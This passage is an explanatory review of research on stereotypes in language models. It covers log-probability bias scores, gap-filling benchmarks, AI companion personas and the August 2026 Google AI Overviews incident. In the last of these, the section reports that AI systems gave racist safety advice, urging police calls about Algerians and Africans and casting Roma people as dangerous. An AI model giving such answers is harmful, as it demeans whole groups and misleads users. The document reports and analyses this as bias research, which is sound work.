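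Earlier tests of this kind often compared only two sentences, such as "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math". Stepanova and colleagues show why that can mislead by adding the opposite claim:

| Beginning | "are good at math" | "are bad at math" |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |

*Average log-probability per token in Llama 3.1 8B, from Stepanova and colleagues. Values closer to zero mean a more probable ending.*

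Both endings are more probable after "Girls" than after "Boys", so the first column alone suggests that the model associates girls with being good at maths, and the second suggests that it associates them with being bad at it. Comparing the endings within each row removes this general preference. After "Boys", the "good" ending leads by 0.11, and after "Girls", the "bad" ending leads by 0.04. The model therefore leans towards the usual stereotype by 0.15. Depending on the model and language, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes produced a contradiction like the one between these two columns.

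To compare models, the researchers converted the log-probabilities into a score. They first calculated *q*, the chance that a model restricted to the two endings would choose the stereotyped one for a given group:

*q* = e^*x* / (e^*x* + e^*y*)

Here *x* and *y* are the values for the two endings. For "good at math", *q* is 53% for boys and 49% for girls. The score is the *mutual information* between group and ending, which measures how much knowing the group helps to predict the ending:

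score = (1/*K*) Σ [*q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

*K* is the number of groups, and *p* is the average of their *q* values. The score is 0 if every group has the same *q*, and 1 if there are two groups and one always gets the first ending while the other always gets the second. For boys and girls in the example, the score is only about 0.001, so the association is tiny, though its direction matches the stereotype.

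The researchers calculated scores for 98 stereotypes that were available in all four languages, averaging over several phrasings of each. They then divided the variation among the 3,528 scores by its source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Type of stereotype, such as gender or region | 10.4% |
| Language | 6.1% |
| Model | 4.4% |
| Particular pairings of language and type | 6.2% |
| Other combinations of these factors | 8.3% |
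| Everything else | 64.6% |

*From Stepanova and colleagues.*

Knowing the model therefore helped predict a score less than knowing the language, and much less than knowing the type of stereotype. The other 64.6% of the variation came from none of these three factors. It includes differences between individual stereotypes of the same type, so the scores for two claims about women can differ far more than the scores from two models.

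The effect of language also depended on the topic. In many models, stereotypes about people from particular regions were weaker in Russian, Spanish and Chinese than in English, while gender stereotypes hardly differed between these languages.

The ranking of stereotypes by strength also depended somewhat on how they were worded. When the researchers split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two random halves and ranked the stereotypes using each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.62. The correlation ranged from 0.56 in Chinese to 0.68 in English.

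The 4.4% figure describes only nine open-weight versions, several of them closely related. A sample that also included the large proprietary models might have shown bigger differences. The score measures the strength of an association but not its direction, and it concerns sentences that a model might never write.

### Open-weight and proprietary models

Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, compared three open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) with three proprietary ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The test used 12,000 Reddit posts that people had written in English, Spanish, French or German, rather than translations, which can lose their local meaning.

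Each model filled gaps in a post by choosing between a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical answer. For gender, Sun removed both the person and the job, because the Spanish word for a female engineer, *ingeniera*, would otherwise reveal the answer. The model chose between "he" with a male engineer and "she" with a female engineer. After ten choices per post, the score was

*B* = |*X* − 5| / 5

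where *X* is the number of stereotypical choices. Five of each gives 0, and ten of the same kind gives 1. A model that always rejected the stereotype would therefore score as badly as one that always chose it.

The open-weight models averaged 0.37 and the proprietary ones 0.22. Every open-weight model scored higher than every proprietary one in all 12 combinations of language and topic. This comparison can't establish that proprietary models are fairer, because the open-weight models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and also differed from the proprietary ones in training data and post-training. All six models are from 2023 or 2024.

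The low scores are also odd. Ten coin tosses per post would give an average of about 0.25, and ten independent choices with any steady preference would give more. GPT-4o scored about 0.18 in English, so its choices must have balanced out more evenly than chance would produce. The order of the answers could be responsible. Sun balanced the order, so a model that often picked whichever answer came first would choose each answer about five times. In that case, part of GPT-4o's low score would reflect choosing by position. Sun warns that a low score doesn't prove that a model is fair, and that scores below the coin-toss level call for a check on whether the ten answers were independent.

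German and Spanish had almost the same average, 0.32, but Spanish scored higher for gender and German for race and religion. English had the lowest average for every model. Within English, posts from Australian forums scored 0.28 and those from Canadian forums 0.22, a gap nearly as wide as the one between English and German. The English score therefore depends on which posts are used, but the posts also differed in topic, so the gap doesn't show that Australian English makes models more biased.

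### The same companion in three models

A developer can also ask several models to play the same person. *Stereotypically Yours* tested three models in the role of an AI companion with a stated race, gender, income and age, using 300 combinations of these traits. The models then completed two questionnaires that psychologists use with people, one about aggression and one about submissive behaviour. The second includes the statement "I do what is expected of me even when I don't want to."

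| Scale and group | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression, Asian | −10.3 | +9.2 | +1.5* |
| Aggression, Black | +1.1* | +21.3 | +7.7 |
| Aggression, Hispanic | −0.2* | +24.6 | +9.5 |
| Aggression, Indigenous | +3.0* | +32.5 | +10.3 |
| Submissiveness, Asian | +5.9 | +11.8 | +5.0 |

*Difference in points between men of each group and White men, from Stereotypically Yours. Aggression scores run from 29 to 145 and submissiveness scores from 16 to 80. An asterisk marks differences that chance could explain.*

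All three models made Asian men more submissive than White men. The results for aggression varied, and whether Asian men were more or less aggressive than White men depended on the model. Someone who moved the same companion from one app to another could get a noticeably different character.

Ministral's large gaps come mostly from its low aggression scores for White characters. Averaged over gender, income and age, these characters scored 76, compared with 97 and 94 in the other two models. Scores for minority characters were mostly similar across the three models. Indigenous characters, for example, scored 108 in Ministral and 103 and 107 in the others.

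Income had a more consistent effect than race. Every model made lower-income characters both more aggressive and more submissive than middle-income ones. The two traits are near opposites, so the researchers suggest that the models were expressing low status in general. In GPT-5-nano, which showed hardly any racial gap in aggression, a lower income raised aggression by 13 points.

These are questionnaire answers, so a companion that rates itself as submissive may not sound submissive in conversation. Qwen's aggression scores also varied a lot when the researchers repeated the questions, so its smaller gaps are less certain.

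### Google's warnings about being alone with someone

In August 2026, members of the public tried a kind of matched prompt on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. On 20 August, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reported that the feature gave racist answers to people who said they were alone with a member of certain groups. *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Drecksler, 2026) summarised some of the English examples. Three days after the first report, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video comparing an Italian with an Algerian, which *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) described in detail.

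| Person in the search | Gist of the answer |
|---|---|
| A Brit | Offer tea and remark on the weather |
| An African | Lock the door, go somewhere safe and call the emergency services |
| An Italian (in French) | Enjoy the Italian charm, but trust your intuition if you feel unsafe |
| An Algerian (in French) | Call or text the emergency services if you feel in danger |

*Answers to searches beginning "I am alone with", from Drecksler and Saliou.*

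The French searches gave the feature more information than the English ones. *Seule* (alone) shows that the speaker is a woman, and *un algérien* shows that her companion is a man. This may explain why even the Italian answer mentioned safety, but it can't explain why only the Algerian answer gave police numbers.

Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reports an exception to the pattern, in which a search about a Haitian produced the reply that origin made no difference. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* (2026), Mitra, a researcher who studies search systems, reproduced a hostile answer about Muslims but got no such answer about Christians or Hindus. Mitra notes that other users had reported similar answers about other religions, and says that results probably vary with the user's location and the time of the search. Google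 may also be sampling from the model's possible answers, according to Mitra.

Google agreed on 20 August that the results were "not what they should be" and promised improvements. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* quotes another part of the reply, which said that the "inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group". According to Drecksler's summary, Google also said that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag. The feature still warned about someone from Virginia Beach after the answers about nationalities had become neutral.

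The Virginia Beach warning supports Google's explanation, since it has no obvious connection with ethnicity. But a flag on the word "alone" would apply equally to a Brit and an African, so it doesn't explain the mention of tea. Random variation could produce a striking pair of answers, and people are more likely to share such a pair than two unremarkable ones.

Saliou's tests of other systems make chance a less likely explanation. She tried similar prompts on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and all three favoured the Western nationalities she tested over several African ones, to varying degrees. All three also presented *gitans*, a French term for Roma people, as dangerous from the start.

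The case concerned danger, not jobs or prestige, so it isn't evidence that these systems give Algerians lower-ranked work. But the advice to call the police resembles implied inferiority in that readers have to infer why they might need the police. The advice doesn't describe the Algerian man, so a regard classifier would have little to score.

### Shared training data or developers' choices

Competing companies train their models on much of the same internet text, which is a natural explanation for the stereotypes they share. These include portrayals of Asian companions as submissive, warnings about Roma people, and the link between non-binary characters and the arts that all 23 models made. The training text would also explain the differences between languages, because Italian and Hindi websites contain different prejudices.

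Models may also share stereotypes because of post-training. Companies use similar post-training methods and test their models on many of the same benchmarks, and they may train on text from one another's models. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute the overlap to both shared pre-training data and similar post-training. Their study compared finished models, so it can't separate the two.

The best sign of a developer's influence is a model that lacks one stereotype but shows related ones. GPT-5-nano had almost no racial gap in aggression but large gaps by income and gender. *Stereotypically Yours* suggests that the model's developer targeted racial stereotypes in particular. It also argues that the stereotype of Asians as submissive is so deeply embedded in training data that it survived every developer's efforts. Both readings are plausible, but the audit didn't include versions of the models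 from before post-training, and nobody outside the companies knows whether a developer ever tried to remove that stereotype.

Le Jeune and colleagues found a similar pattern in *StereoTales* when they had the 23 models rate the harm of the same associations that the British raters had judged. The models rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and those about age, religion, education, income and immigration status as less harmful. The gaps were at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but models from American, European and Chinese companies shared the pattern. Developers have long tested for gender bias and have given class much less attention. Education and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations in the stories, so a developer who used a model to screen its own output would have the weakest protection against some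 of the most harmful stereotypes.

A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training. Stepanova and colleagues compared both versions of some models and found that the post-trained versions were not generally less biased. However, their test measured the probabilities of fixed sentences, while post-training is mainly meant to change how models answer users. The earlier contrast between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 showed that post-training can make the adjectives a model applies to Black people much more favorable while leaving those for AAE speakers almost unchanged. Comparing stories from both versions of several open-weight models would be more informative than either result.

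Developers can also change a product without retraining the model, for example by adding a filter or a new instruction. Google's answers about nationalities became neutral soon after journalists contacted the company, probably too soon for retraining. The French answer about the Algerian was still circulating three days later, so a correction may have reached English searches first, unless the comedian had recorded her video earlier.

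Both explanations are probably partly right. Models learn many associations from training text, and developers suppress the ones they look for. If so, models would be most alike in the stereotypes that no developer has targeted. This would also explain why Törnberg's 19 models all penalised AAE for its tone but rarely penalised Black names.

### Why a ranking of models doesn't carry over

Models from the French company Mistral appear in several of these studies, and their standing depends on the measure:

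| Study | Mistral model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Le Jeune and colleagues | Several | Somewhat fewer harmful associations than models from Google and Alibaba |
| Sun | Mistral 7B | More even choices than the other two open-weight models, less even than the proprietary ones |
| *Stereotypically Yours* | Ministral-14B | By far the largest racial gaps in aggression |
| Van der Linden and colleagues | Mistral-medium | Only one gender among the personas in a typical occupation |

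These results don't contradict each other, because a model can avoid linking Jewish characters with finance and still write every nurse as a woman. Google's models are also hard to rank. Gemini 2.5 produced the most varied personas in one audit, while Gemini 3 Flash produced the most harmful associations in another. The studies also used different model versions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the inconsistency comes from the measures and how much from changes to the models.

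Even within one study, chance can create a ranking. In *StereoTales*, 15% of the associations were harmful and each model had about 200 harmless ones, which implies an average of roughly 35 harmful ones per model. If all 23 models had that same underlying average and harmful associations occurred independently at random, the highest and lowest counts would typically differ by about 23. The actual counts ranged from 20 to 45, a difference of 25. This calculation is rough, because associations that appear in nearly every model vary less than it assumes. But it is a good reason to ignore the order of models in the middle of the list, and Le Jeune and colleagues describe the gaps between companies as statistically inconclusive.

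A model's rank also depends on what a study counts. A model that rarely mentions religion in its stories has few chances to show religious stereotypes, so it could rank well by writing vaguer characters. In Sun's test, a model could rank well by choosing answers by their position.

Framing can also vary between versions, because a name such as "Gemini" covers a series of models and the products built on them. A new version may have different training data, post-training and filters, and a company may change the filters without announcing a new version. By the time Islam Channel reported on the search about being alone with a Muslim, Google's feature was describing the situation as "completely normal, safe", so anyone who repeated the test then would have recorded a different result under the same product name.
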